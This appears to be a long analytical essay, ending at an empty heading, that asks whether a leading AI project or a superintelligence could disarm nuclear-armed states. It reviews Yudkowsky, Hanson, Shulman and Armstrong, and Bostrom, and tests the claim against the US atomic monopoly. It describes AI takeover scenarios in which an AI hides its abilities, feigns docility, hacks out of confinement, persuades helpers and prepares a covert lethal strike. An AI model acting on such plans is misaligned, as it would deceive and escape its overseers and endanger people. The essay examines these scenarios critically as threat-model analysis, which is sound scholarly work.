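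Secrecy is probably the best way to fill this gap. For most of the week the AI would depend on ordinary computers, which people could destroy or switch off, but they would have no reason to do so if they did not know what was happening. By the time they found out, the AI's machinery might be too widespread to bomb. On this account the AI never has to defeat the world's nuclear arsenals, because it stays hidden until they can no longer hurt it. This explanation is weaker if the work takes 150 days and involves a staffed laboratory, since somebody would be more likely to notice.

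Secrecy would help a government much less if it used an AI against a rival. Even after a complete surprise attack, the rival's submarines would still be at sea, and their crews might be able to fire at the attacker's cities. The government would have to disarm its rival, which Yudkowsky's chain of steps does not include.

The 2006 draft makes a more general argument for expecting new weapons. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun talk as if guns had grown on trees. Humans "invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves," he wrote. Early humans had poor claws and teeth, and another species looking at them would have seen no sign that they would one day build tanks.

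The comparison between humans and lions is a good reason to expect that a much more intelligent opponent could invent something its victims had not thought of, but a weaker reason to expect this to happen quickly or safely. By Yudkowsky's account, humans took tens of thousands of years to get from caves to skyscrapers. Lions also had no weapons that could destroy human cities in retaliation, whereas an AI would start in a world where people already had guns.

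The rival Yudkowsky described most precisely was another AI. In his example, the first AI solves protein folding three days before the second and achieves molecular manufacturing six hours before it. The first can then potentially disable the second's research before it produces anything. Whether six hours is enough depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. If they double every 15 minutes, as Gubrud suggested, six hours allows 24 doublings, giving the first AI a lead of almost 17 million to one. At the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's figure of 10,000 seconds per doubling, the lead is about four and a half to one. At one doubling a day, it is only about 1.2 to one. At that rate, the first AI could not count on overwhelming numbers, though it might still win with one well-aimed act of sabotage.

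### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky also assumed that one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. He debated this in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden increase in an AI's abilities.) The two men disagreed about whether one project could outpace the world economy and whether innovation consists mostly of a few large insights or many small ones.

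Hanson expected AI to advance through many small discoveries and doubted that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. If useful discoveries are mostly small, no single organization is likely to make more than a fraction of them. A project also has to buy chips, electricity and tools from other companies, and its discoveries tend to leak as competitors copy them or hire its staff. Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with that of farming and industry, which greatly accelerated growth without letting one small group take over the world.

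A project's small size at the start matters less than whether it can keep its gains to itself. Suppose a project has a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles that capacity every month. If the rest of the world doesn't grow, the project will match it in about 20 months. If enough of the project's discoveries leak for the rest of the world to double every two months, catching up will take about 40 months, and the rest of the world will also have grown about a millionfold by then. If everyone grows at the same rate, the project never catches up.

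Yudkowsky's best reply is that an AI could improve the mind that makes the discoveries. Farming and science changed what people knew, but the human brain stayed much the same. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, he noted that the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex. He argued that this modest difference had enormous effects. A project that found a comparable improvement would have little reason to share it and might soon need less from its suppliers.

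He also argued that many small improvements could lead to a sudden jump, and compared this to the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly piled up uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 more. The reaction then doubled every two minutes. If each neutron had led to slightly less than one more, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 others on average, one improvement produces a chain of about 1,700 before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006, the process can continue without limit.

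Hanson's side has a good answer to this too. Every generation of neutrons behaves in much the same way, but the easiest improvements to an AI may come first, so each later improvement would lead to fewer new ones. Several projects using similar methods might also cross the threshold at about the same time. Humans may have pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely because language let them share discoveries, which would favor a large network over an isolated mind.

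There was little evidence to settle the matter. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) raised open questions about how much an AI would gain from using its intelligence to improve itself.

The answer affects how much time nuclear powers would have to respond. If Hanson was right, they would probably advance at similar rates and could fix weaknesses in their arsenals as they appeared, much as Gubrud had expected. If Yudkowsky was right, one project might gain an enormous lead before anyone could react, but it would still need a way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

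### Disarming nuclear rivals

The definitions in Bostrom's paper on the singleton, written in 2005 and published in 2006, do not fill this gap. Bostrom (2009) wrote that molecular manufacturing might make possible weapons that "dwarf" thermonuclear bombs and biological weapons in destructiveness. He listed superintelligent machines as a separate danger. Greater destructiveness would not by itself protect an attacker. The hydrogen bomb was far more powerful than the atomic bomb, but neither superpower could use it to escape retaliation.

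Carl Shulman, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Singularity Institute, approached the subject through arms control. Some writers had proposed regulation to slow AI, and others had replied that competition between countries would defeat it, sometimes citing failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear technology in this respect. His abstract does not mention disarming a nuclear-armed state.

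Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) addressed that possibility in an extended abstract for a paper on AI arms races. They accepted that nuclear weapons would still deter an opponent with somewhat better technology. A country slightly behind in drones, for example, could defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They did not expect the next generation of military technology to change this.

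Shulman and Armstrong argued that a state that got advanced AI a few months or years before its rivals could use it to speed up all its other research. The rivals could then be many technological generations behind, even if they were only months behind on the calendar. Shulman and Armstrong thought this gap was much more likely than a one-generation advantage to let the leader "safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals."

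That is a comparison of two possibilities, without an estimate of how likely either is. It also depends heavily on how much AI accelerates research. If the leader is six months ahead and AI makes research ten times as fast, the lead equals five years of ordinary progress, which might not be even one generation of major weapons. If research is a hundred times as fast, the lead equals 50 years, and at a thousand times it equals 500.

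To judge how long a lead might last, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first nuclear tests by the first five nuclear powers, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps range from three to eight years, so a lead of months or even years in AI is not far-fetched. But they pointed out that Soviet spies had infiltrated the American bomb project and that Britain had taken part in it. An AI program might be even easier to steal in a useful form, because a thief could copy the finished software, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb.

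Shulman and Armstrong thought a leading state could use its advantage to establish a monopoly on AI and military power. They expected this to take far fewer lives and resources than it would have taken the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949. They also thought a country could secretly break an arms control treaty and become strong enough to withstand any later punishment.

They argued that a state with decades of extra progress would probably find some way to disarm its rivals, but they did not name the technology. Their argument did not depend on molecular manufacturing. This makes it less vulnerable to doubts about any particular invention, but also harder to test, because it does not specify which requirement for retaliation would fail. The leading state would also need time to turn its research into working weapons, and it would have to trust them enough to risk its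 own cities on their first use.

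## Bostrom's Superintelligence and what it says about nuclear arsenals

Shulman and Armstrong had argued that a short lead in AI could become a long lead in weapons, and Yudkowsky had described how a program might acquire physical power. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 5 he considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to control the future, and in chapter 6 how a superintelligent machine could take over the world. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and he hedges most of what he writes about particular events.

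### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

Bostrom thinks the chance that one project wins depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts days and the second project is months behind, the first will finish before the second starts. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Between these extremes, either outcome is possible.

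To gauge the likely gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop (pages 80 to 82).

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
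| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

These figures depend on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but the 36-month gap is measured to 1955, when it tested one that got most of its power from fusion. Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Espionage and published research often helped the country that was behind. He thought globalization and better surveillance might shorten future gaps, but he doubted they would disappear, because one team may have a better idea and a rival could need many months to switch to it.

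None of these gaps allowed one superpower to dominate the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defends the idea that one AI project could pull far ahead, but accepts that this did not happen in the Industrial Revolution, when at least a few leading nations always kept each other in check. The argument for expecting AI to be different is that the same gap in time might produce a much larger gap in ability.

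On pages 82 and 83, Bostrom gives an example in which takeoff lasts a year and the leading project is six months ahead. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to what he calls the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence.

| Months since the leader reached human level | Leading project | Following project |
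|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human level | Below human level |
| 6 | Three months before crossover | Human level |
| 9 | Crossover | Six months before crossover |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Three months before crossover |
| 15 | Strong superintelligence | Crossover |
| 18 | Strong superintelligence | Strong superintelligence |

The gap is six months throughout, but in month 12 one project has a superintelligence while the other has an AI that still depends mainly on people to improve it. Under these assumptions, any lead of more than three months would let the leader finish before the follower reached the crossover. Five of the six historical gaps are longer than that, although two are longer by only a month.

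Why growth might speed up after the crossover is the subject of a simple model on pages 75 and 76. An AI improves at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of the work. In one version, the difficulty falls in proportion as the AI becomes more capable. If *I* is the AI's capability and *c* is a constant amount of outside effort, then before the crossover

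d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*

and after it, when the AI's own effort also counts,

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

If capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. At that point, a follower six months behind would have less than four times its capability at the crossover, so the leader would be about 260 times as capable as the follower.

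The result depends heavily on how the difficulty changes. If it stays constant and the AI does all the work, capability grows exponentially, and a six-month lead always means the same ratio of capability. That ratio is 64 to one if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.3 to one if it doubles every 18 months. Bostrom offered the equations as illustrations, and wrote on page 77 that nobody yet knew how the difficulty would change around human level.

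Bostrom concluded that the lead in his example would be decisive and would let the leading project disable its competitors. But the model is about how good an AI is at improving AI, and he noted that growth takes somewhat longer when it depends on building things, such as computers or factories. In the example, the leader has six months before its rival also has a superintelligence. Sabotaging a private company's computers in that time might be fairly easy, but attacking a nuclear power's project could lead to retaliation.

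Bostrom wrote on page 84 that a powerful state might destroy a foreign AI project it could not acquire, "especially if the host country lacks an effective deterrent." This implies that a country with such a deterrent could protect its project, at least for a while. He did not explain whether the deterrent would still work against a state that had already built a superintelligence, or what would make it fail.

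### The six superpowers

Chapter 6 is about what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom thought ordinary measures of intelligence were little help, because someone who learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would still not know what it could accomplish. On page 94 he listed six strategically important tasks. An AI good enough at one of them has what he called a superpower.

| Superpower | Skills | Uses that Bostrom lists |
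|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI and improving minds in other ways | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting | Achieving distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting helpers, influencing governments and talking its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stealing money and computing power, and hijacking infrastructure or military robots |
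| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies and working out how to develop them | Creating a powerful military force, a surveillance system or automated space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that people will pay for | Buying influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom set a very high standard for "good enough." He explained on page 104 that an AI has the technology research superpower only if it is substantially better at research than the rest of civilization combined. The same standard applies to intelligence amplification and economic productivity. An AI that earned several billion dollars a year would not have the economic superpower, because that is about a ten-thousandth of the world economy.

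An AI that could outperform all the world's laboratories would probably design better weapons than anyone else, but this follows largely from how Bostrom defined the superpower. It is harder to say whether the first superintelligence would have it. Bostrom wrote on page 93 that a "full-blown" superintelligence would have all six superpowers, so the answer depends on how soon an AI would become full-blown.

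Technology research is the superpower most closely connected to new weapons. Bostrom imagined a specialized engineering AI that could turn a rough description of a computer or weapon into a molecular design. The AI might also work out how to get from existing biotechnology to molecular manufacturing. He was not sure such a narrow system could do this, since it would have to deal with unexpected faults, predict how its designs would behave in use and find out how to obtain materials.

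Bostrom qualified his argument in an endnote on page 277. A superintelligence would be extremely good at designing and modeling new structures, he wrote, but where this cannot replace physical experiments, its advantage may depend on its access to equipment. The doubt about Yudkowsky's week-long route to molecular manufacturing is similar, but the problem may be more serious for weapons meant to defeat nuclear arsenals. A system for finding submarines, for example, would need tests in real oceans. A government could practice on its own submarines, but an AI working in secret would find this much harder.

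Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, questioned whether even a very productive AI project would be militarily strong. In the 2014 discussion of chapter 5 that KatjaGrace hosted, one participant argued that an AI team with a billion-dollar budget would not need to outproduce the whole economy if it could overcome the most important armies. Christiano replied that even if the team became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He added that war requires large investments in people and equipment, so he thought other actors were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. But he accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could be decisive.

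### The takeover scenario

Bostrom wrote on page 95 that a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He then turned to the machine itself, which might act against the project that built it. He assumed that the machine wanted power and had no equals, and described a takeover in four phases on pages 95 to 97:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. At first, its programmers do most of the work.
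2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better than the programmers at designing AI. Its intelligence rises rapidly, and it acquires the other superpowers.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it is and perhaps pretends to be docile. If it is on an isolated computer, it hacks its way out or persuades someone to connect it to the Internet. It then gets money and computing power, and acts in the physical world through robots, automated laboratories or people it has hired or persuaded.
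4. **Overt implementation.** The AI is now strong enough to stop hiding. It might begin with a strike that kills everyone and eliminates any automatic systems capable of intelligent opposition.

Molecular manufacturing could provide the weapon for this strike. The AI would develop the weapon in secret during the third phase and distribute it before anyone noticed. If the weapon could copy itself, the AI could start with a single device. Bostrom imagined replicators spreading around the world at concentrations too low to detect. At a set time, nanofactories making nerve gas or mosquito-like robots would appear "simultaneously from every square meter of the globe."

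The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square meters, so one nanofactory would have to double about 49 times to supply one for every square meter. This would take less than 14 hours at Drexler's estimate of 1,000 seconds per doubling, or seven weeks at Treder's slower rate of one doubling a day. Material is a greater difficulty. If each nanofactory weighed a gram, together they would weigh about 510 million metric tons, and half of that would have to come from the last doubling. Smaller devices would need less material, but each could do less damage. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could probably devise more effective ways of killing people.

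Secrecy would protect the AI from nuclear retaliation, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, although Bostrom did not make this point. Some submarine crews might survive an attack by gas or small robots because they are sealed in underwater, but they would not know who had attacked or where to aim. Bostrom suggested that the AI might have spread over the Internet, so some of its computers could be in the crews' own country.

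The AI might not need new weapons. On page 97, Bostrom wrote that it could gain power by hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets, distorting the flow of information or hacking into existing weapons. He thought these methods might be "unnecessarily slow" because they depend on human minds and bodies. An AI with its own infrastructure could use manipulators that work at molecular or atomic speed.

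That comparison leaves out the time needed to develop the infrastructure. If molecular manufacturing needed ten years of experiments, an AI that could take over a government in two years would have no reason to wait for it. The argument for new weapons therefore depends on the AI being able to develop them quickly as well as use them quickly. If such weapons were impossible, Bostrom's conclusion about AI takeover could still hold, but it would then depend on how well politics, markets or hacking worked against states with nuclear weapons.

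### Why a government might hold back and an AI might not

At the end of chapter 5, Bostrom noted that the United States did not conquer the world when it alone had atomic bombs, and then considered whether a power with a decisive advantage would use it. He gave several reasons why a human organization might not use its advantage to form a singleton, and argued that these reasons might not stop an AI (pages 88 to 90).

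Part of the difference is in what people and machines might want. Most people would not bet everything they own on even odds of doubling it, and a state would not usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. On average, both bets leave the gambler with as much as they started with. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to such a bet, and would accept it if the odds were slightly better.

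This matters for nuclear deterrence because an AI that expected to gain control of the world, and perhaps much of the universe, might attempt a disarming strike at odds that few governments would accept, such as the 13 percent in the earlier illustration. That would make an attack more likely without improving its chance of success. The AI would also have to consider whether waiting could improve its odds.

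People also follow rules that are not meant to maximize anything. They may avoid risk for its own sake, settle for an outcome that is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits. Bostrom added that leaders often seem to be acting out a role. An AI need not share any of these habits, although its designers could try to give it some.

Uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Even revolutions that succeed in taking power often fail to produce what their leaders promised, so people are wary of unprecedented and irreversible actions. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might understand its situation better and hesitate less. For a disarming strike, though, much of the uncertainty is about facts such as where a submarine is at a particular moment. An AI could make better use of the available data than people can, but it would still need enough data to find the submarine.

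Groups also have trouble trusting their own members. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 take power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 might exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 might exclude the remaining 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to oppose the first takeover. A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem. Bostrom acknowledged in an endnote that the problem might return if a group of people controlled the AI, though by then they might have better ways to make binding agreements.

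His last reason is cost, and it is the closest he comes to dealing with nuclear arsenals. He wrote on page 89 that an American attempt at world conquest would have had almost unthinkable costs, even during the nuclear monopoly, but that enough technological superiority would make the costs far smaller. If a country were so far ahead that it could "safely disarm all other nations at the press of a button," with nobody hurt and almost no damage, he wrote, a first strike would be much more tempting. With even greater superiority, a country might persuade the others to disarm voluntarily through an extremely effective propaganda campaign about the benefits of global unity.

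### Does the definition assume that retaliation fails?

The passage about the button shows why a country might attack if it could disarm everyone safely, but not that any country could. Bostrom called this degree of superiority "almost magical." Shulman and Armstrong had written about safely disarming nuclear rivals three years earlier, but they gave a reason to think it possible, since AI might put one country many generations of technology ahead. Bostrom could have made a similar argument using his example of the two projects, but he did not do so on page 89, and he did not estimate how large a lead the button would require.

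The definition of a decisive strategic advantage raises the same difficulty. A project has this advantage when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (p. 78). If a nuclear power can still refuse to submit and back its refusal with an effective threat of retaliation, the leading project does not dominate the world and so does not have a decisive strategic advantage. Any project that does have one must therefore have overcome this obstacle somehow, but only because the definition requires it.

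Defining a term this way is fine, but a writer who moves from a lead in AI to a decisive advantage needs to explain the step between them. Chapter 5 gives good reasons to think that one project might reach superintelligence months before another. Concluding that the first project could dominate the world also requires believing that an unrivaled superintelligence could overcome every existing military force, including hidden nuclear weapons. Neither chapter explains how it would disarm submarines or mobile launchers.

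*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, is a philosophical reconstruction of the book that makes the gap easier to see. It turns chapter 6 into a single premise, that a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. This premise is more definite than much of the chapter, but the book's larger argument needs something like it.

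The definition may also be weaker than it first appears. Bostrom treated the harm involved as a reason why someone might not use a decisive advantage, so an advantage can be decisive even if using it would do great harm. He thought that the United States might have had a decisive military advantage in the 1940s even though using it would have been horrific. On this reading, a country could have a decisive advantage if it would win a nuclear war and rule the world afterward, despite losing many of its own cities. The threat of retaliation might then still deter it from attacking. An AI without cities or citizens could accept such destruction much more easily, provided that enough of its computers and factories survived.

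### What the illustrations can establish

Bostrom expected readers to find fault with the details of his takeover scenario. He wrote on page 97 that the details were unknowable and "intended for illustration only." A superintelligence could probably find a better plan than people can, so he preferred to reason about its abilities in general.

This is a good defense against some objections. Even if a mosquito-sized robot could not carry enough poison to kill someone, a superintelligence might still succeed, because it could choose another weapon. Similarly, one can be confident that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

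But confidence in the grandmaster depends on the position. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however well they play. An AI that faces hidden nuclear weapons may be more like a grandmaster at the start of a normal game or more like one with only a king, depending on physical facts such as how far away a sensor can detect a submarine and whether self-copying machines are possible. Greater intelligence would help the AI discover and use these facts, but it could not change them.

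Bostrom also wrote that a concrete scenario can "at best" set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goals. If people can describe a workable plan that takes a week, a superintelligence should need no more than a week. But a plan that depends on an impossible machine sets no bound, and molecular manufacturing had not been shown to work when he wrote.

Bostrom made a related assumption on page 96, that the AI would not choose a plan so stupid that even people today could see why it would fail. This rules out many science fiction stories in which humans win because the machine makes an obvious mistake. It also means that if readers can see that submarines would destroy the AI's computers after a particular attack, the AI would probably not attack that way. But the assumption does not imply that a better attack exists. The AI might instead cooperate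 with governments for many years, or take a gamble that was likely to fail, a possibility Bostrom allowed for in an endnote.

New weapons come up again on page 177, where Bostrom imagined two projects that become superintelligent a few days apart, with neither able to dominate the other. A second breakthrough might then give one of them a decisive advantage. The most obvious candidate was a higher level of AI, but he added in parentheses that the breakthrough could also be in nanotechnology or a military technology nobody had yet imagined.

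Bostrom thought research might by then be thousands or millions of times faster than humans could do it, so a lead of a few days could be decisive. At a thousand times human speed, three days would be worth about eight years of research. But he also pointed out that the lead would not matter if spying and copying sped up just as much. The rival would have a superintelligence too, which it could use to protect its nuclear weapons. And the leader would have only three days to turn its eight years of research into working weapons.

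## The American atomic monopoly as a precedent

Bostrom's example of a power that held back is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. He offered it as a loose comparison (*Superintelligence*, pp. 87–88), writing that during the monopoly and for some time afterward the country's military lead was perhaps already decisive, or could have been made so.

Bostrom described two ways the United States could have tried to use its atomic monopoly. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and then threatened or carried out a first strike against the industry behind any nuclear program in the Soviet Union or elsewhere. Or it could have used its bombs to bargain for a strong international government, a United Nations without vetoes that would hold the only nuclear weapons and have the authority to stop anyone else from making them.

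His wording covers both the claim that the American arsenal of those years was already decisive and the claim that the United States could have made it decisive with more effort. The first claim is easier to check because the government has since released the numbers.

### Bombs and bombers

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals. These appear to be mid-year counts, since *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, gives at least nine bombs for June 30, 1946, and 13 for the end of June 1947. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, by NRDC, an environmental group, gives higher figures for the end of each year, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same figures.

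| Year | Official count | NRDC, end of year | Official total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The two series do not really conflict. Each NRDC figure is, after rounding, halfway between the official counts for that year and the next, so it looks like a December estimate based on the official totals. The same method gives the United States about 190 bombs on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first one.

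Very few people knew this at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. Outsiders were still guessing in the 1980s, when the government had not yet released the totals for 1949 and after. Norris and colleagues estimated then that there had been 700 warheads by 1950, more than twice the official figure.

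The early bombs were also poor weapons. The Mark III, a production version of the Nagasaki bomb, was too big and heavy, had weaknesses in its tail and took a long time to assemble. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, but none was assembled. The first design suited to mass production, the Mark IV, went into production in March 1949, about five months before the monopoly ended.

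These shortages were partly avoidable. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945), the general in charge of the wartime bomb project, expected production to rise from three bombs a month in August to seven a month in December, and possibly much higher in 1946. At seven a month, the United States would have added 42 bombs in the first half of 1946, but its actual total by the middle of that year was nine. Norris and colleagues blame scarce materials, laborious production methods and a lack of certain components, including high-explosive castings. A government determined to exploit its monopoly could presumably have solved some of these problems sooner, which gives some support to Bostrom's claim that the United States was in a position to achieve a decisive advantage.

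In September 1945, air force planners wanted at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, so that the United States could attack any other world power or combination of powers. Groves thought the request excessive. The arsenal passed the lower number some time between mid-1948 and mid-1949, and the higher one only after mid-1951.

Early atomic bombs weighed about four tons, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. SpeedReaders' *The Silverplate Bombers*, a review of a history of these planes, puts the number modified between 1944 and 1947 at 65. The historian David Alan Rosenberg counted only 23 still operational at the end of 1946, and Jacob Battle gives 22 for 1947. By then the Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out an attack, had lost half its manpower to demobilization. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the bombs and controlled their assembly.

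The official history *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995) dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947. Tight budgets then slowed the work until the Korean War began in 1950. For most of its monopoly, therefore, the United States lacked a force that could use atomic weapons on a large scale.

### What an atomic attack was expected to do

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two each from the army, the navy and the air force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined a war plan code-named Trojan, which called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. Rosenberg puts the number of bombs at 133.

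The committee expected the attacks to kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The expected deaths were less than a seventh of Soviet deaths in the Second World War. The committee concluded that the attacks "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the Soviet leaders' control. It thought most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight.

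For these estimates, the committee assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, because a separate study was examining whether the bombers could get through. The committee also assumed a typical aiming error of 3,000 feet. It estimated that deaths would be about 1.5 million if only half the bombs arrived.

They did not know much about the targets either. They had planned to work out the damage factory by factory, but they lacked current information on too many plants. Instead, they estimated how much of the Soviet Union's urban area the bombs would destroy and assumed that industry would suffer accordingly. They admitted that some of their percentages were unrealistically precise.

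American planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic installations. In May 1949, three months before the first Soviet test, the committee found that it had too little confirmed information to assign any of them to a target. It also had no evidence that the attacks on the 70 urban areas would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic program by accident. This is a serious problem for the first strike that Bostrom described, since its purpose would have been to prevent other countries from getting the bomb.

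The Soviet army could also have hit back. The committee thought the atomic offensive would not seriously impair the army's ability to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Soviet Union could therefore have threatened something the United States cared about a great deal, even though it had no atomic bombs. A country can seriously harm its attacker's interests without having the same kind of weapon.

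In its report, the committee still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending." It expected the attacks to destroy or badly damage about three-quarters of Soviet oil refining capacity and all production of high-octane aviation fuel. The Soviet advance would have slowed as fuel stocks ran out, though nobody knew how large those stocks were. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but they described the report's conclusions about morale as informed opinion on a controversial subject.

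So the United States might well have won a long war that began with atomic bombing, but it would still have had to defeat the Soviet army and then occupy, or at least inspect, an enormous country. That is far from Bostrom's press of a button, though it may come close to a decisive advantage on the broader reading of his definition.

### An argument between readers

Readers of Bostrom's book argued about this case in the 2014 online discussion that KatjaGrace hosted. Joshua Fox suggested that the Manhattan Project may have produced a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with the few bombs it had in the first year and then built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, though he was glad the United States had not tried.

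A commenter called Lumifer found this unlikely. In 1941 and 1942 the Soviet Union had lost a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and had recovered. Losing a few cities would not, in Lumifer's view, cripple it, even if the bombers got past Soviet air defenses, which were fairly good by 1945. Lumifer thought Stalin would probably have responded by taking the rest of Europe. Fox agreed that it was hard to tell.

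Neither of them gave figures, but the official record supports Lumifer's view. Fox's attack would have used between two and nine bombs in the first year and perhaps 13 by the end of the second. Harmon's committee considered a much larger attack and still did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. The losses of 1941 and 1942 are an imperfect comparison because they came over many months, which gave the Soviet government time to move factories east, while atomic attacks would have been more sudden. But with so few bombs, most Soviet industry would have escaped.

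Katja Grace, who led the discussion, argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world in this way, it was already a large fraction of the world, and a small group would have found it much harder. Another commenter doubted that anyone could have kept such domination for long. Both points bear on whether a small AI project could take control. The Manhattan Project depended on the resources of the world's largest economy, and the bomb would have been of little use without an air force and overseas bases.

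### Calls for preventive war

Bostrom named Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann as prominent intellectuals who favored launching or threatening a first strike. Writers still disagree about what each man advocated.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued after 1945 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and should be willing to go to war if it refused. Newspapers reported a talk he gave at Westminster School in November 1948 as a call for an atomic attack. Russell wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war, but had said that the democracies should be ready to use force and should make this clear to the Soviet government. In the 1950s he denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had, and explained that he had expected the threat to be enough.

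Russell's defenders describe this as a conditional threat, not a proposal to attack. There is a real difference, but it may not be large, because such a threat works only if the person making it is prepared to carry it out, as Russell acknowledged in the interview. In a private letter of May 1948, he wrote that he expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe and did not think later reconquest could repair the damage. He still believed that the United States would win in the end and that the war would be worth fighting.

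The evidence about von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, is less direct. It is mostly his reported remark that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do so today. *Life* magazine printed the remark in 1957, after his death, and later writers usually date it to 1950. People who knew him confirmed that he favored preventive war. But if the date is right, he made the remark after the monopoly had ended, so it is weak evidence of what he thought the United States could have done in 1946 or 1947.

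The government did not follow this advice. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed in a speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

During its monopoly, the United States did not get its way even in lesser disputes. In 1948, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Truman answered the blockade with an airlift and sent B-29s to Britain, but those planes were not equipped for nuclear weapons. The bomb may have helped discourage Soviet forces from shooting down the transport aircraft, but Stalin kept the blockade in place for almost a year.

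American leaders had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and declined to use it for conquest, but this is weak evidence about what they would do with a better weapon. Truman had moral objections to preventive war, but he also had few bombs, and the Soviet army could reach America's allies. Nobody can say how he would have acted if an attack had involved few losses and been certain to work. An AI might be less reluctant than any government, for the reasons Bostrom gave at the end of his chapter, but in Truman's position it would have faced the same shortage of bombs.

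### The Baruch Plan

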